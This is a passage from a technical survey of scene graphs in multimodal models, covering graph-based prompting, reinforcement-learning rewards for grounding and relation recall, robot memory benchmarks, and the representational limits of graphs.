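*Compositional Chain-of-Thought Prompting for Large Multimodal Models* (Mitra, Huang and colleagues, 2023) introduced a simple version that uses only prompting. The model receives the image and the question, and writes a graph of the objects, attributes and relations relevant to the question. It then receives the image, the question and the graph, and answers. The name comes from chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before its answer.

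The table compares this method with asking directly and with the ordinary instruction to think step by step. SEED-Bench consists of multiple-choice questions about images, and WHOOPS! contains pictures that defy common sense. The Winoground column gives the percentage of items passed.

| Model and prompt | SEED-Bench | Winoground | WHOOPS! |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-13B, direct | 68.2 | 17.3 | 47.3 |
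| LLaVA-1.5-13B, step by step | 66.7 | 19.8 | 46.6 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B, own graph | 69.7 | 22.3 | 61.2 |
| GPT-4V, direct | 69.1 | 33.5 | 64.8 |
| GPT-4V, step by step | 72.5 | 41.0 | 65.5 |
| GPT-4V, own graph | 74.0 | 43.3 | 67.8 |

The graph helped both models, but most of GPT-4V's gain on Winoground also appeared with ordinary step-by-step reasoning. On seven types of SEED-Bench question, LLaVA-1.5-13B scored 69.9% directly, 70.7% with a caption it had written, and 72.1% with a graph. The 7-billion-parameter version of LLaVA-1.5 did not improve noticeably. The graph also brought no gain on two benchmarks that use COCO and Visual Genome images, which Mitra and colleagues attribute to the models having trained on those images.

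Researchers still use these prompts, for example in *Are Vision Language Models Cross-Cultural Theory of Mind Reasoners?* (2025). Bansal, Kapoor and Pandey argue that a single graph written in one step can miss both the wider context and details the question needs, so they combine two graphs in *Zero-Shot Vision Language Reasoning via Dual-layer Scene Graph Chain of Thoughts*.

Neither approach checks whether the graph is true. Wu and colleagues added such a check in their 2024 bottom-up reasoning method. Grounding DINO tries to detect each object in the model's graph, both alone and with its attributes. BLIP, which scores how well a text fits an image, compares each triple with the region around its two objects. The method removes objects that Grounding DINO doesn't detect.

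The model then compares the question with the verified graph and rewrites the question if it assumes something false, such as a cat that isn't in the picture. If the answer requires background knowledge, the model states that knowledge as separate claims and checks them against web search results.

Wu and colleagues removed parts of the method to find out which ones mattered. The graph was useful mainly because other models could correct it. On questions with misleading premises, LLaVA-1.5 got 26.6% of object questions and 15.3% of attribute questions right without a graph. An unverified graph raised these scores only to 27.6% and 17.3%, while a verified one raised them to 35.4% and 24.3%. Checking the question was at least as important, since removing that check lowered the scores to 24.1% and 14.1%.

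### Training with boxes and depth

Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Scene Graph Thinking*, train a model to name and locate the relevant things as it reasons. They build the graphs for their training data automatically, mostly from photographs in a large collection called SA-1B:

1. Qwen2.5-VL-72B, a large multimodal model, lists the main objects with their attributes and boxes. The program enlarges each box and runs the model again to find the object's parts.
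2. Another model estimates the depth of every point in the image. A segmentation model outlines each object inside its box, so that the program can take a depth range from the object without including the background.
3. The program uses the boxes, depths and parts to construct relations. Yang and colleagues chose this over asking the multimodal model for relations directly, which they considered unreliable.

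Each entity has a category, attributes, a box and a depth range. The language model GPT-OSS-120B receives the graph and a caption and writes questions, answers and reasoning. The 120,000 resulting examples include 30,000 about spatial relations, 25,000 about attributes and 25,000 that require several steps, such as finding a cyclist and then reading the number on the bicycle. The rest are captions, counting questions and requests to locate something.

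The reasoning lists each entity's name with its box and depth range. In one published example, the question is whether a jar is to the left or right of a pitcher. The trained model places the jar between 564 and 671 pixels from the left edge and the pitcher between 770 and 908, and concludes that the jar is on the left. If the boxes are right, anyone can check the conclusion by comparing the numbers.

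After training on these examples, the model goes through reinforcement learning on another 26,000. It writes eight responses to each question, a program scores them, and training makes the responses that beat the group's average more likely. The score for a response is

R = (g₁ + … + g_T) / T + (s₁ + … + s_T) / A + r_acc + r_fmt

T is the number of entities named in the reasoning, and A is the number that a language-model judge considers necessary for the question and answer. The terms r_acc and r_fmt reward a correct answer and the required format. The other two terms are the new rewards:

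- The grounding reward g is 1 if a multimodal judge finds that the contents of an entity's box match its description, and 0 otherwise.
- The relevance reward s has five levels from 0 to 1, depending on how well the entity fits the question and the correct answer.

Suppose the question is "What colour is the coat of the woman beside the bicycle?" The reasoning includes the woman, the coat and the bicycle, but the bicycle's box is wrong. The grounding term is 2/3, and the relevance term is 3/3 if the judge counts all three entities as fully relevant. The correct answer, "red", receives the accuracy reward.

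The table shows how each part of the training changed the accuracy of Qwen2.5-VL-3B. V* tests whether a model can find small details in large images, and CVBench tests spatial understanding in two and three dimensions.

| Training | V* | CVBench-2D | CVBench-3D |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.4 | 67.0 | 66.5 |
| Questions and answers only | 79.1 | 72.8 | 66.4 |
| Questions, reasoning and answers | 83.2 | 75.5 | 69.7 |
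| Plus reinforcement learning for answer and format | 85.9 | 76.2 | 69.3 |
| Plus grounding reward only | 85.0 | 74.6 | 67.6 |
| Plus relevance reward only | 87.1 | 76.9 | 71.5 |
| Plus both rewards | 89.0 | 77.8 | 72.3 |

More than half of the gain on CVBench-2D came from the new questions and answers alone. On CVBench-3D, the new questions and answers didn't help, and the whole gain came from the reasoning and the two rewards. This makes sense because the reasoning includes information about depth.

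The grounding reward lowered all three scores when used alone. Yang and colleagues suspect that the model learned to name conspicuous but irrelevant things. The formula makes this likely, because adding an easy entity with a correct box raises the average of g. The relevance reward neither adds nor subtracts anything for such an entity.

The V* result is the least surprising, because 20,000 of the 26,000 reinforcement-learning examples came from the V* training set. The test has 191 questions, so the last step from 85.9% to 89.0% represents only six more correct answers. On MMStar, a more general test, the 7-billion-parameter version improved only from 60.3% to 62.3%.

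### Relations without a reward

Neither new reward covers relations. If the reasoning about the coat also stated that the woman was riding the bicycle, its score would not change. Yang and colleagues left relations out because several can be valid for the same pair of entities, so rewarding only one predicate would penalize other correct descriptions. Strict scoring of scene graph generators has the same problem.

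They argue that any valid line of reasoning has to pass through the right entities, so rewarding those entities is enough. But reasoning can include the right entities and still connect them wrongly. The accuracy reward catches this only when the wrong relation leads to a wrong answer.

The accuracy of the training graphs is also relevant here. Yang and colleagues had Gemini 3 Pro, a model from a different company, examine 1,000 of them before filtering. It accepted 94.5% of 22,029 entities and 92.9% of 26,283 relations. A claim like "the woman is beside the bicycle" needs two correct entities and a correct relation, so if errors are independent, the probability that all three are right is

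0.945 × 0.945 × 0.929 ≈ 0.83

The independence assumption has a limited effect on the result. If the errors never coincide, the figure is 1 − 0.055 − 0.055 − 0.071, or about 82%. If they coincide as much as possible, the figure is 93%. With independent errors, a chain of three entities and two relations would be completely correct about 73% of the time.

These figures are for the raw graphs, not the finished training examples or the trained model's own reasoning. Later filters removed many errors, and human reviewers found fewer than 1% of a random sample of the finished examples faulty. The audit measured only precision, because Yang and colleagues considered it impractical to list everything the graphs had missed. Without a recall figure, we can't tell how much a relation's absence from a graph should count against a claim.

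### Rewards that overfill the graph

*Compile Scene Graphs with Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2025) does reward relations. Its model, R1-SGG, writes a complete graph with boxes and is rewarded mainly for recall of the annotated triples. A triple counts only if all three labels match exactly and both boxes overlap the annotated ones by more than half.

This worked well by the usual measure, recall. On VG150, ordinary training on example graphs gave Qwen2-VL-7B a recall of 9.6%, and 39.5% of its outputs weren't valid graphs. Reinforcement learning then raised recall to 23.8% and reduced invalid outputs to 0.08%. GPT-4o had a recall of zero on this test, even though Wu and colleagues scored GPT-4's graphs at 76.0 for relations on Visual Genome images. The main reason is probably that GPT-4o couldn't place the boxes accurately.

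Chen and colleagues also tried softer rewards, which gave partial credit for similar words or overlapping boxes. The strict reward produced the highest mean recall, 11.4%, compared with 9.6% and 5.6% for the softer ones.

All three rewards divide by the number of annotated items, so a model loses no reward for writing extra triples. Suppose annotators recorded six relations, and a model writes six triples, three of which match. Its recall and precision are both 50%. If it adds 20 guesses and one matches, recall rises to 67% while precision falls to 15%. One version of R1-SGG produced triples such as (wheel, on, horse).

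Makarov, Gizetdinov and Yudin (2026), in *SceneGraphVLM*, changed the reward to discourage this. With P for precision, R for recall and u for the share of triples that match no annotation, the part of the reward that concerns relations is

3R + P + 2F1 − u²

The six-triple graph now scores 2.75 and the 26-triple graph 1.94, so guessing extra triples no longer raises the score. Makarov and colleagues also removed training images without annotated relations, because the model could otherwise learn from the penalty to write empty graphs.

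They compared the two systems on PSG, using exact matching:

| Model | Relation precision | Relation recall | Relation F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-SGG | 10.5% | 36.4% | 15.8% |
| SceneGraphVLM before reinforcement learning | 27.2% | 19.4% | 21.3% |
| SceneGraphVLM after reinforcement learning | 33.8% | 21.7% | 25.3% |

The new reward improved both precision and recall, but SceneGraphVLM was already much more precise than R1-SGG before reinforcement learning. Most of the difference between the two systems therefore comes from something other than the new reward.

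The penalty also relies on the closed-world assumption that any relation missing from PSG's annotations is false, but those annotations are far from complete. A model can therefore lose reward for including a true relation that nobody annotated, and it may learn to omit what annotators usually omit. Its graphs would then be tidier, but a claim's absence from the graph would be a weaker reason to doubt the claim.

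### Does the answer depend on the graph?

Even an accurate graph may have little influence on the answer. In one example from *Scene Graph Thinking*, the model calculates the difference between two bars in a chart and gives both bars a depth range of 107 to 115. A flat chart has no depth, so these numbers can't have contributed to the answer.

Phrases like "I observe" aren't evidence that the model used the image either. GPT-OSS-120B wrote such phrases in the training data using only a graph and a caption, without the image. *SceneAlign* (2026) similarly instructs a model to write reasoning from a scene graph as if the graph were the scene, without mentioning the source.

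A direct test of whether an answer depends on the graph is to change one item in the graph, keep the image the same and ask the question again. Suppose the model wrote (woman, beside, bicycle) and answered that she was standing. If changing the triple to (woman, riding, bicycle) changes the answer to "riding", the answer depends on that triple. If the answer stays the same, the model probably relied on the image. The test also needs control edits that should not affect the answer, such as changing the colour of her coat.

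The model would be right to ignore the false triple, since the image contradicts it. But then a reader couldn't take the triple as the reason for the answer. Editing an item that the image leaves unclear would avoid this conflict between answering accurately and relying on the graph.

Mitra and colleagues ran cruder versions of this test on LLaVA-1.5-13B. They deleted one kind of item from the model's graphs, replaced the graph with an unrelated one, or hid the image when the model answered. The table gives percentage accuracy on three types of SEED-Bench question.

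| Available when answering | Attributes | Spatial relations | Interactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image only | 68.9 | 51.5 | 73.2 |
| Image and own graph | 71.8 | 54.5 | 74.2 |
| Image and own graph without attributes | 71.2 | 52.5 | 72.2 |
| Image and own graph without relations | 71.8 | 52.8 | 74.2 |
| Image and unrelated graph | 67.2 | 50.2 | 75.3 |
| Own graph only | 47.1 | 38.5 | 50.5 |

Deleting the relations didn't change the score on questions about interactions, and it lowered the score on spatial relations by 1.7 points. Deleting the attributes lowered the score on questions about attributes by only 0.6 points, although the full graph had raised it by 2.9. So most of that gain didn't depend on the attributes written in the graph. Perhaps listing the relevant objects was enough to help the model find the right part of the image.

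Replacing the model's own graph with an unrelated one lowered its scores surprisingly little. Mitra and colleagues report an average drop of 5.6 points, but that can't be right, because none of the seven question types fell by more than 4.6. They also told the model to use the unrelated graph only as a framework for reasoning. A model given a false graph without this instruction might rely on it more.

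These figures are changes in accuracy, which can understate how many individual answers changed. If 10% of answers went from right to wrong and 8% from wrong to right, accuracy would fall by only two points. Counting how often the answer changed to match a particular edit would give a clearer result.

Makarov and colleagues' work on video shows that a graph in the prompt can have a large effect. When SceneGraphVLM wrote a graph for a frame, they gave it the previous frame's graph. Its score, the average of its F1 for objects and for relations, was 0.688 when people had annotated the previous graph and 0.365 when the model had written it. Neighbouring frames often have nearly the same graph, so copying the previous one works well if it is correct but repeats any errors in it. To reduce the model's dependence on the previous graphs, they corrupted those graphs during reinforcement learning.

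Another approach is to withhold the image when the model answers. *360° Image Perception with MLLMs* (Tran, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) describes Free360, a system that does this for photographs that cover every direction. A multimodal model finds the relevant objects, describes a close-up of each, and judges the relation between two objects after a program rotates the view to centre them. A program also records whether each object is in front of the viewer, behind, left, right, above or below.

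The model then receives the question and the graph as text. If the graph doesn't contain enough information, the model must reply "CANNOT ANSWER", and only then does it get the image again. When it answers from the graph, all its information about the image comes from the graph, though it may still guess from the wording of the question.

On 1,532 questions, Free360 raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-VL-7B from 38.1% to 45.3%. People scored 86.3%. The largest gain, from 30.4% to 53.3%, was on questions about where something is relative to the viewer. For these questions, the program calculates the direction from the position of the object's box, so the model doesn't have to judge it.

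### When the same model writes both

A model that answers from a scene graph it wrote itself can carry the graph's errors into its answer. Even if it answers from the image instead, the same misreading of the image can make both the graph and the answer wrong. Agreement between them is therefore weaker evidence that the answer is correct than agreement with an independent graph.

Suppose a model answers that a woman is riding a bicycle, and such answers are right 80% of the time. When the answer is right, the model's own graph contains "riding" 95% of the time. When it is wrong, the graph still contains "riding" 80% of the time, because the model repeats its mistake. Finding "riding" in the graph then multiplies the odds that the answer is right by 0.95 / 0.80, or about 1.2, which raises the probability from 80% to only 83%.

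A separate generator might miss half of the true relations but repeat this mistake only 10% of the time. Finding "riding" in its graph would multiply the odds that the relation is true by 5 and raise the probability to 95%. The less complete graph is much better evidence because its errors differ from the model's.

Disagreement can still be informative. If the model's own graph doesn't contain "riding", the odds are multiplied by 0.05 / 0.20, and the probability falls from 80% to 50%. If the relation were missing from the separate generator's graph instead, the probability would fall only to 69%. With these figures, a model's own graph is poor at confirming its answer but useful for spotting answers that need another look.

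A second model doesn't guarantee independence. In *Scene Graph Thinking*, a Qwen model built the training graphs, smaller Qwen models learned from them, and a newer Qwen model judged the boxes during reinforcement learning. If these models share a weakness, it could pass through all three stages. Gemini 3 Pro's audit is more independent, but having people check a sample would show whether Gemini makes some of the same mistakes.

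## MomaGraph-R1: scene graphs as a household agent's memory

A household robot often can't check the image again when someone asks about a room it has left. If it kept only a scene graph, anything missing from the graph is lost. Pandey, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Do Vision-Language Scene Graphs Serve as Memory*, measured how much such graphs retain by having an agent walk through simulated houses and then answer questions.

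The graphs came from MomaGraph-R1, a 7-billion-parameter multimodal model for household robots. Ju, Liang and colleagues (2025), who introduced it in *MomaGraph*, trained it by reinforcement learning on about 1,050 graphs. Each graph includes only what a robot needs for one task, such as the fridge and its handle for "Open the fridge". On their own planning benchmark, the model scored 65.1% when it planned directly and 71.6% when it wrote a graph first. A memory has to hold more than these graphs do, because nobody knows in advance which objects a later question will be about.

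### Answerability

In each of 200 test episodes, the agent walks through two to seven rooms and records an average of about 42 images. MomaGraph-R1 writes a graph of each image, and a program merges the graphs. The merged graph has one entry for each type of object in each room. Each entry lists the first and last images in which that type of object appeared, and the highest count of it listed for any one image.

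Each episode has four multiple-choice questions, such as whether the robot saw a sink before a houseplant, which room it saw a bed in, or how many chairs were in the kitchen. The correct answers come from the simulator's records.

A trained model's accuracy on these questions is a poor measure of what the graphs contain. After training on the benchmark, a model given no memory and a blank image got 64.8% right, because some answers are much more common than others. Given MomaGraph-R1's original graphs, it got 71.4%.

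Pandey and colleagues therefore measure answerability, the share of questions that fixed rules answer correctly from the graph alone. For the question about the sink and the houseplant, the rule compares when each first appears. For the question about the bed, the rule returns the room if the graph lists beds in only one room. If the graph lacks a necessary item or fits several options, the rule gives no answer, which counts as wrong.

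The rules aren't trained, so they can't benefit from "bedroom" being a common answer. An incorrect graph can still lead to a correct answer by luck, especially on the 175 of the 800 questions that have only two options. The rules cover only the benchmark's eight question templates, so nobody has measured answerability for freely worded questions.

### What the graphs left out

The original graphs had an answerability of 27.2%. They contained 24.1% of the object types visible in each image, and only 8.3% of small objects within 1.5 metres. Of the false entries, 57% were object types that didn't appear anywhere in the episode.

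The prompt partly caused this. It included the episode's first question and told MomaGraph-R1 to list only doors, hallways and entrances if the object in that question was in another room. The program that turned the merged graph into text then left out doors.

The graphs contained only 1.1% of the true relations, so r in the first section's odds formula is 0.011. Even if the graphs never contained a false relation (f = 0), a relation's absence would multiply the odds of a claim by 0.989, lowering its probability from 80% to 79.8%. Together, the repairs described below raised r to 0.044, which would lower the probability to 79.3%. Finding a relation could still be informative, but only if false relations were extremely rare. With r at 0.011, f would have to be about 0.0004 for a found relation to multiply the odds by 25, as in the first section's example.

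Answerability doesn't reflect this weakness, because none of the eight rules uses a relation. When Pandey and colleagues replaced the predicted relations with the simulator's better ones, the trained model's accuracy changed by only −0.2 points. The benchmark thus tests memory for objects, rooms and times, and a graph with no relations could do well on it.

### Four repairs

Pandey and colleagues made four changes. They doubled the images' width and height to 512 pixels, and wrote a new prompt to have the model list every visible object, choosing from 106 names. They added a filter that renames or deletes object types that MomaGraph-R1 often gets wrong. Finally, they treated all images between two door crossings as one room, because the model's room label had changed 13.6 times per episode, compared with 2.1 actual room changes.

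The table shows the results in percent. Precision, recall and F1 refer to object types.

| Graphs | Precision | Recall | F1 | Correct room | Answerability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 45.8 | 24.1 | 31.6 | 45.2 | 27.2 |
| Larger images, new prompt | 47.5 | 50.1 | 48.8 | 49.1 | 36.2 |
| Plus filter | 65.7 | 49.2 | 56.3 | 49.1 | 35.2 |
| Plus door crossings | 65.7 | 49.2 | 56.3 | 71.8 | 37.4 |
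| All four, with a milder filter | 57.1 | 53.7 | 55.4 | 71.8 | 39.9 |

The filter improved F1 by 7.5 points but lowered answerability by one point. That drop is within the margin of error, but it can be traced to the questions about order, where correct answers fell from 34 to 24 out of 73. The filter deletes 25 types of object entirely, including laptops, although 45% of the laptops that MomaGraph-R1 listed were really there. With the laptops deleted, the rule can't determine whether the robot saw a laptop before a bed.

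The milder filter deletes only nine types. It has a slightly lower F1 but raises answerability by 2.5 points, more than the margin of error. F1 depends mostly on objects that appear in many images, while a question may depend on an object that appears in only a few.

The door crossings raised the score for counting the rooms visited from 32.8% to 59.5%, but lowered the score for identifying which object was in a given room from 40.7% to 24.8%. The program assigns each object to the room where the agent is standing, so it records a fridge seen from the bedroom through a doorway as being in the bedroom.

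This filing rule limits even a graph with no recognition errors. Perfect graphs of the same images, built from the simulator's records, reach an answerability of 59.9% when each object is filed under the agent's room. Filing each object under its actual room raises this to 80.4%. Most of the remaining loss comes from the benchmark, which computes the correct answers from six sampled images per episode, while the memory covers nearly all of the episode's images. Perfect graphs of just those six images reach 97.5%.

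The gains from the repairs are provisional. Pandey and colleagues used 300 test images to choose the prompt and image size, and could see test results when they chose the milder filter. The door crossings came from the simulator, and a real robot would have to detect them. If it missed a quarter of them, answerability would fall to 34.2%, lower than without this repair.

### Common answers score higher

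A baseline that always gives the most common training answer for each type of question scores 49.4%, higher than any of the predicted graphs. It answers "before" to every question about order and "2" to every question about how many objects are in a room.

The comparison is harsh on the graphs, because the rules gave no answer to 44.6% of the questions even after all four repairs. Pandey and colleagues also tried giving the common answer whenever the rules gave none, which scored 58.9%. From these figures one can work out how the two methods did on the questions that the rules did answer:

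| Graphs | Questions answered by the rules | Rules correct on these | Common answer correct on these |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 50% | 54% | 46% |
| All four repairs | 55% | 68% | 50% |

The repaired graphs contain useful information but lack the answers to many questions. A robot that said "I don't know" in those cases would be more useful than its answerability score suggests.

Counting is the weakest point. Always answering "2" is right for 63.1% of the questions about the number of objects in a room, while the predicted graphs score between 5% and 11%. The graphs don't track individual objects. If one image shows two kitchen chairs and a later image shows a third, the merged graph records two chairs, because it keeps the largest number from any one image. Adding the counts from all the images would instead count a chair again each time it appeared. To avoid both errors, the program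 would need to identify each chair across images.

But most of the counting error seems to come from objects that MomaGraph-R1 missed or invented, not from missing identities. Counts from the original graphs were off by 1.30 on average, and counts from the repaired graphs by 1.08. A graph that also lacked identities but listed every visible object correctly was off by only 0.35.

The answers to another 120 questions, which ask for totals across the whole house, are themselves doubtful. In *Do Embodied VLMs Actually Use Their Scene-Graph Memory?*, Garg, Pandey and colleagues (2026) report that the majority vote of four people who had seen whole episodes was about as accurate as chance on such questions.

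### Swapping the memory

A trained model's accuracy rose from 71.4% with the original graphs to 75.9% with the repaired ones and 83.4% with perfect ones. Garg and colleagues found that the gain over having no memory came almost entirely from questions about the route, such as what the robot saw first. Accuracy on these questions rose by 30.1 points, compared with 0.2 points on questions about what was in which room.

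Pandey and colleagues also took the model trained on the original graphs and gave it the memory from a different episode. Its accuracy fell by 8.1 points to 63.3%, about the same as with no memory, so the model did rely on what the graphs contained.

Garg and colleagues also trained a model that received the graph twice, once as text and once as numerical vectors. Swapping the text lowered the score by 16.4 points. Swapping the vectors changed 12 of 800 answers, while repeating the test changed 9. The model had learned to ignore the vectors, which accuracy alone wouldn't have revealed. A model that received only the vectors did use them.

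### Real video

Pandey and colleagues then tried graph memory on VSI-Bench, a set of questions about videos of real rooms. They used a version from which researchers had removed many questions that models could guess without the video. Some shortcuts remain, as *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"* (2025) acknowledges. MomaGraph-R1 wrote graphs of 16 frames per video, and another multimodal model, Qwen3-VL-8B, answered 2,362 questions. The table shows its scores in percent.

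| Input | Overall | Counting | Order of appearance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frames only | 47.3 | 46.5 | 59.1 |
| Frames and the scene's own graph | 44.0 | 35.3 | 53.8 |
| Frames and another scene's graph | 43.8 | 37.3 | 46.2 |
| Graph only | 28.6 | 12.1 | 42.5 |

Adding the graph lowered the overall score by 3.3 points, which is outside the margin of error. A graph from another scene lowered it just as much, so the correct graph's content had no measurable benefit overall.

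The control doesn't show why. The extra text may distract the model from the frames, or the graph may contradict them. The prompt gave MomaGraph-R1 a list of names to use, but 37% of the names it wrote were not on the list. Qwen3-VL-8B may also have ignored the graph's content, but this is unlikely to be the full explanation. On questions about the order of appearance (last column), it scored 7.6 points higher with the correct graph than with the wrong one, so it probably used some of the content. Pandey and colleagues suggest adding filler text of the same length, or shuffling the graph's entries, to separate these explanations.

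In the simulation, the model received a blank image, so the graph was its only source of information. In the video test, it also received the same 16 frames that MomaGraph-R1 had used, so the graph could help only by making something in them easier to use. The video test also left out the filter and the door crossings, and it used only one model to write the graphs and one to answer.

### A graph that the model can query

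*SpaceMCP* (Izhac, Yoshida and Clark, 2026) reports the opposite result on VSI-Bench with a different kind of graph. The system reconstructs the room in 3D and stores each object's position and size in metres. The answering model, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, names the objects it needs and calls functions that compute distances or directions from the graph. This raised its score from 55.8% to 71.8%.

When Izhac and colleagues pasted most of the same facts into the prompt as text, the score was only 61.7%. Judging by the percentages, they probably used just 29 questions per task, so this smaller gain of 5.9 points could be due to chance. They also used a different answering model from Pandey and colleagues and did not use the debiased questions. Counting was again the weakest task, at 46.2%. Their system merges detections from different frames if they are within half a metre of each other, so it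 can combine two neighbouring chairs into one or split a large sofa in two.

Du, Ropero and colleagues (2026), in *GraFT*, separated errors in the graph from the model's difficulty in using it. On five types of VSI-Bench question about counts, sizes and distances, OpenAI's o3 scored 53.2% from the video. Given a graph as text instead, it scored 56.5% when the graph was built automatically and 89.3% when it was based on human annotations. The main obstacle for o3 was therefore errors in the graph. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a much smaller model, scored 55.4% with the text of the annotated graph, but 92.3% when code did the calculations. A small model like the one in Pandey and colleagues' video test might therefore need help with the calculations even if its graph were correct.

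## What an image shows that a graph leaves out

A scene graph can lack a fact for two reasons. Often the format could have held the fact but it was never recorded, like the small objects that MomaGraph-R1 missed. Better annotators or a better generator can fill such gaps. In other cases, the format has no place for the fact. For example, the formal definition that Zellers and colleagues use allows only relations between two objects, so it can't represent "between", which involves three.

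One way to tell these cases apart is to look for two images that would have the same graph even if it recorded everything the format allows. If a claim is true of one image and false of the other, no lookup in the graph can settle it. The lookup gives the same result whether the claim is true or false, so r equals f in the odds formula and the odds don't change.

*Scene Graph Generation* (2022), a survey, is more optimistic. It argues that a perfect graph of a scene would be unique, so it is reasonable to use the graph in place of the scene when working with language. But even if each scene has only one correct graph, many different scenes can share it. The table gives an example of each kind of loss.

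| Kind of fact | Image | Closest graph | What is lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three or more things | A bollard between a woman and a bus | (bollard, beside, woman), (bollard, beside, bus) | That the bollard separates them |
| Groups and quantifiers | Ten cyclists, all but one in helmets | Ten cyclists, nine "wearing helmet" triples | That there are no other cyclists, and that the tenth is bareheaded |
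| Shape, angle, degree | A ladder leaning steeply to the left | (ladder, leaning on, wall) | The angle and the direction |
| Viewpoint and depth | A woman facing the camera, a bicycle to the left of her in the image | (bicycle, left of, woman) | That the bicycle is on her right |
| Pictures within pictures | A tiger on a bedroom poster | (tiger, on, poster), (poster, on, wall) | That there is no tiger in the room |
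| Written text | A cyclist passing a "No cycling" sign | sign: "No cycling"; (cyclist, near, sign) | That the cyclist is breaking a rule |
| Events and intentions | A waiter tripping, his tray in the air | (tray, above, waiter) | That he has tripped and didn't mean to throw it |
| Mood and style | An empty bench in fog, in faded colours | bench: empty; (bench, in, fog) | The bleakness |
| Jokes and metaphors | A revolver loaded with cigarettes | (cigarettes, in, revolver) | The message that smoking kills |

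Allowing any words as a predicate avoids some of these limits, as in (bollard, stands between the bus and, woman). But the bus is then only part of the predicate, so a program that looks up the bus won't find this relation.

### Relations among three or more things

Some facts that link three things can be split into pairs without losing information. *Machine Knowledge* (2020), a survey of knowledge bases, gives the example of a person's birth, which links a person, a date and a city. It can be split into a birth date and a birthplace because each person is born only once.

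"Between" relates three objects, and splitting it into pairs can lose track of which ones go together. Suppose a bollard stands between a woman and a bus, and also between a tree and a lamp post. Split into pairs, this becomes four triples of the form (bollard, between, woman), which don't show whether the woman belongs with the bus, the tree or the lamp post. *HyperRAG* (2026), which deals with knowledge graphs, argues more generally that any straightforward split into pairs loses the original groupings, the role of each participant, or the number of times the same participants occur together.

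The obvious remedy is a relation with more than two places. *SceneHGN* (2023), a system that generates 3D rooms, uses a five-place relation for four chairs around a table. But listing the members isn't always enough. *Hypernetwork Theory* (2025) points out that ordinary many-place relations are sets that don't assign roles to their members, so {man, woman, umbrella} fits both a man handing a woman an umbrella and a woman handing one to a man.

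Knowledge bases such as Wikidata handle this with an extra node. Here the node would stand for the handover, and three ordinary triples would link it to the giver, the receiver and the umbrella. *Machine Knowledge* warns that such nodes make a graph tedious to query. To check a model's sentence, the text parser would also have to build the same kind of node from it, or the two graphs wouldn't match.

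Arrangements of three things can be hard for models too. *Left-Right Symmetry Breaking in CLIP-style Vision-Language Models Trained on Synthetic Spatial-Relation Data* (2026) tested small models on rows of three objects, where three statements of the form "A is left of B" are true. The best model ranked a true statement first about 83% of the time, but it ranked all three true statements in its top three at most 15% of the time. It had trained only on images with one or two objects, so these figures don't estimate how well current multimodal models would do.

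Claims about a whole group, such as "every cyclist wears a helmet", raise a different problem, because a scene graph can't record that its list of objects is complete. Suppose each image shows ten cyclists, one of them bareheaded, and the graph generator finds each cyclist 90% of the time. In about one image out of ten, it misses the bareheaded cyclist, and the graph then seems to support the false claim. When it does find him, the graph has no helmet triple for him, but that could also mean the generator overlooked his helmet. Marking absence explicitly, as RadGraph does, would remove that ambiguity.

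"Most of the crowd have umbrellas" is harder still. The program can't count people if the graph represents the crowd as a single entity. Representing it as hundreds of entities would require the program to tell them apart, and MomaGraph-R1's merged graphs couldn't distinguish even kitchen chairs from one another.

### Shape, angle and degree

Two ladders that lean at the same angle, one to the left and one to the right, have identical bounding boxes. A mask, which marks exactly which pixels belong to an object, distinguishes them, and a program can measure the angle from it. To check the claim that a ladder leans "steeply", someone still has to decide which angles count as steep.

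The philosopher Fred Dretske's *Sensation and Perception* (1981) gives a general account of this kind of loss. In his terms, a signal carries a fact in digital form if it carries no more specific information about the thing, and in analog form if it does. The sentence "The cup has coffee in it" carries its fact in digital form. A photograph of the cup carries the same fact in analog form, because it also shows roughly how much coffee there is and what the cup looks like. Similarly, a description can place a yellow ball between a red ball and a blue one without specifying which of those two is on the left, but a picture has to put one of them there.

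Dretske also explains why the loss is useful. In his example, a speedometer registers 100 equally likely speeds and controls a device with four tones, the third of which sounds from 25 to 49 miles per hour. The speedometer carries log₂ 100, or about 6.6 bits of information, and the third tone carries log₂ (100/25), or 2 bits. The tone sounds the same at 32 and 43 miles per hour, and classification requires some loss of this kind. A scene graph depends on the same kind of loss. The triple (woman, riding, bicycle) can check a claim because it fits every image of a woman riding a bicycle, whereas a record that kept every detail would fit only one image.

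Nelson Goodman drew a related distinction in *Languages of Art* (1968). He called a set of symbols dense if it has infinitely many, ordered so that there is always a third between any two. For instance, if even the smallest difference in length makes two lines different symbols, no measurement can determine exactly which symbol a given line is. Goodman held that pictures belong to dense systems and that languages don't. By this standard a scene graph belongs with languages, since a list of 50 predicates has nothing between "on" and "above".

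Guczalski (2022), in *The Density of Symbol Systems*, argues that Goodman's definition can't be applied to pictures as he intended. Other critics have often pointed to digital pictures, which use a finite set of symbols. A file with a million pixels and 24 bits per pixel has a finite number of possible states (2 to the power of 24 million). A digital photograph therefore isn't dense in Goodman's sense, although it contains far more detail than its graph.

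In *Analog and Digital* (1971), David Lewis replied to Goodman that a representation can be analog without being dense. One of his examples is a computer in which a resistor set to 137 ohms represents the number 137. Frigerio, Giordani and Mari proposed a different test in *On representing information* (2013), by which a code is digital if a list defines it and analog if a rule does.

This last version is the most useful for scene graphs because it suggests a remedy. A graph can contain both kinds of code, since its predicates come from a list and its box coordinates follow a rule. If the graph stores the ladder's angle in degrees, a program can define "steeply" later, when there is a claim to check.

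### Viewpoint and depth

When a woman faces the camera, a bicycle to the left of her in the image is on her right. A simple matcher would reject the true claim that the bicycle is on her right, because the graph contains (bicycle, left of, woman). Recording whose viewpoint the relation uses would solve this, but the relation would then need three arguments instead of two.

Benchmarks have rarely tested spatial relations from a first-person perspective. *Can Multimodal Large Language Models Understand Spatial Relations?* (2025) reports that only 6% of VSR, an older benchmark, uses one. *Lost in Space?* (2026) reports nearly perfect scores for GPT-5 and the larger Qwen models on questions about simple positions within an image, although models still struggle to work out how the camera moved between two images. A graph that contains only "left of", "right of", "above" and "below" may therefore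 be checking the spatial claims that the best models are least likely to get wrong.

Two-dimensional bounding boxes also leave out depth, so GenEval's rule could reject a correct picture of a suitcase under a table. Depth ranges like those in *Scene Graph Thinking* would help, although a model has to estimate them and can get them wrong.

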